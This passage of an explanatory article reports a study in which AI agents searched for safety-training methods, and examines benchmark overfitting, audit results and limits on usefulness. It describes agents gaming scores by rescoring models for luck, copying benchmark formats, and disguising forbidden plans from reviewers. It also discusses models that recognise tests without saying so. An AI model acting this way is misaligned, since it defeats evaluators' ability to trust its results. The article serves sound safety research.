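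For the remaining checks, the researchers chose among the leading methods by their held-out scores, so the held-out benchmark became another validation set. When they applied the chosen methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, the improvements carried over.

They also used Petri, an auditing tool in which one language model invents a situation and talks to the model under test to try to provoke bad behaviour. Another model rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. The trained models scored better than the original ones for almost every failure and conversation length. This is the most independent of the checks because nobody had selected a method by its audit score.

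### How much of the gain the audit confirmed

Chen and colleagues looked more closely at two failures, using 100 audit conversations for each of four methods. These ranged from the worst to the best of the methods that had made some progress on the benchmarks.

| Method | Deception | Hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
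| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Best benchmark score | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The best method for hidden instructions closed 79% of the gap on the benchmarks and a similar 86% on the audit, where the score started at 8.7 and a perfect score is 1. The best method for deception closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks but only 28% on the audit. The benchmark and audit scales are not strictly comparable, but the deception method's audit score of 5.7 means that the audit still provoked a good deal of deception.

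For both failures, nearly all the improvement came between the bottom and the middle of the ranking. For deception, choosing a mid-ranked method instead of the top-ranked one would have caused no measurable loss. The researchers caution that four methods per failure are too few to show whether gains stop after that point or just become small.

Using several benchmarks seems to have mattered. When a team of agents optimised only one benchmark for hidden instructions, its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but 2% on a second, and made a third worse. The researchers then ran three more teams on jailbreaks, each with a different single benchmark. Each team made progress on its own benchmark, but its best method's average score on the others hardly changed. This is direct evidence for measuring a goal in several ways during a search, though the right number of benchmarks probably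 varies with the type of failure.

### The comparison with human researchers

Twenty-eight people with at least a year's experience in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. Each person could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it.

However, the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 noisy scores, so it is biased upwards. Chen and colleagues mention both problems and do not treat this as a direct comparison. They add that researchers at leading laboratories might have had better ideas.

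The agents' advantage over the human ideas seems to have come more from repeated measurement than from better initial ideas. On six of the seven failures, the agents took between 2.8 and 14.5 hours to overtake the best human idea, so their first proposals were no better than it. In a separate experiment, 30 runs that started from human ideas did about as well as 30 that did not. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both trained the model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure.

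In a fairer experiment, people would get the same evaluator and 48 working hours. At the study's pay rate of $150 an hour, that would cost $7,200 per researcher. Five agents cost about $960 for 48 hours at the study's rate of $4 an hour each, excluding the graphics processors.

### Cheating by the agents

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier project by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, had given reason to expect cheating, so the new study checked for it. Monitors read the full record behind each of 1,601 methods and confirmed cheating in 39 (2.4%).

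In 26 of these, an agent scored the same model again in the hope of a luckier result. One agent called this "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, the training data copied a benchmark's format, and in eight, the agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. In one of those eight, the agent wrote that it could "defend it as a generic pressure pattern". Some cases belong to more than one group.

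Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three for its failure, and none became a reported result. The one that came close repeatedly measured a method that already worked well. This is the winner's curse produced on purpose. Averaging all the scores of the same trained model, instead of keeping the highest, would remove the incentive.

The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitors recognised. Planting known examples of cheating among the records would show how many the monitors miss. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent that optimised harder for its score might overfit the held-out data or tamper with the scoring.

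### Side effects that the limits allow

A model can avoid helping criminals by refusing every request, so a search for safer models also needs to limit how much usefulness is lost. The main study rejected any method that clearly reduced a model's scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. It counted a reduction as clear only if the 95% confidence intervals before and after training did not overlap, which required a fall of roughly 11 to 13 points.

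Scores for following instructions fell for all ten winning methods, and five of them fell by 9.5 to 12 points, which is much of the allowed drop. Ten falls out of ten is less improbable than it sounds, because some of the methods share an original model and therefore a baseline score. But counting a fall only when the intervals don't overlap is also a lenient test. If the intervals are equally wide and the two scores are independent, a standard test of the difference detects a fall about 1.4 times smaller, or 8 to 9 points here, and would probably have rejected those five methods. The claim that the methods preserved general ability is therefore too generous.

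Two longer searches also selected models that barely met a limit, this time on refusals. Teams of 12 agents spent a week training two larger models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour at once. Chen and colleagues rejected any version that refused significantly more harmless requests than the original. For the smaller model, the highest-scoring version reached 48.0 but refused too many harmless requests. The best permitted version scored 21.6, and the lower end of its confidence interval for refusals was exactly at the limit. The winning version of the larger model met the refusal limit by a margin of 0.001.

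Without the limit, both searches would have returned less helpful models. But a selected model this close to the limit may have passed by luck. Measuring refusals again on new conversations would show whether it did, and setting the limit slightly stricter than necessary would leave room for error.

### What the checks would miss

Chen and colleagues also tried the method on a model close to release. Claude Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and the best set closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score. The released model, after Anthropic's full safety training, closed 72%. Because this search used the Petri audit as its fitness metric, the audit was no longer an independent check. The 65% is the best of dozens of scores on that audit, while the released model was trained separately. A second audit, with different situations and a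 different judge, would make the comparison fairer.

The main study kept its audit separate, but the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both conducted and judged it. If the judge overlooks a subtle kind of deception, running more conversations will not reveal it. A judge from another company would help, but separately trained models can share errors, as the image classifiers did.

Tests can also miss rare failures. If 100 conversations contain no serious failure, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, with 95% confidence. The week-long searches used 548 conversations per version, which lowers the limit to about 0.55%. At that rate, a chatbot that holds a million conversations a day could still have about 5,500 failures daily. No benchmark exists for failures that nobody has thought of. The researchers suggest training a model to predict the failures of each new generation from those of earlier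 ones, but they have not tested this.

Further training could also undo the improvements. Anthropic says the team did not test whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is a normal part of developing a commercial model.

The checks are weakest against a model that recognises a test. In the searches on larger models, a judge also rated how aware each model seemed of being evaluated, and the researchers rejected versions that seemed more aware. The judge can rate only what appears in the conversation, so a model that recognised a test without mentioning it would pass. New benchmarks and invented situations make a test harder to recognise by its content, as Ofria's varied inputs did, but a model might still recognise them as tests.

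Ofria solved his problem by measuring the programs in the environment where they normally ran. A developer could do something similar by applying the audit's scoring rules to a sample of ordinary conversations and comparing the results with those from the audit. This would need safeguards for users' privacy and a large sample to find rare failures. Some failures would be found only after they had affected someone, so developers would still need to test systems before release.
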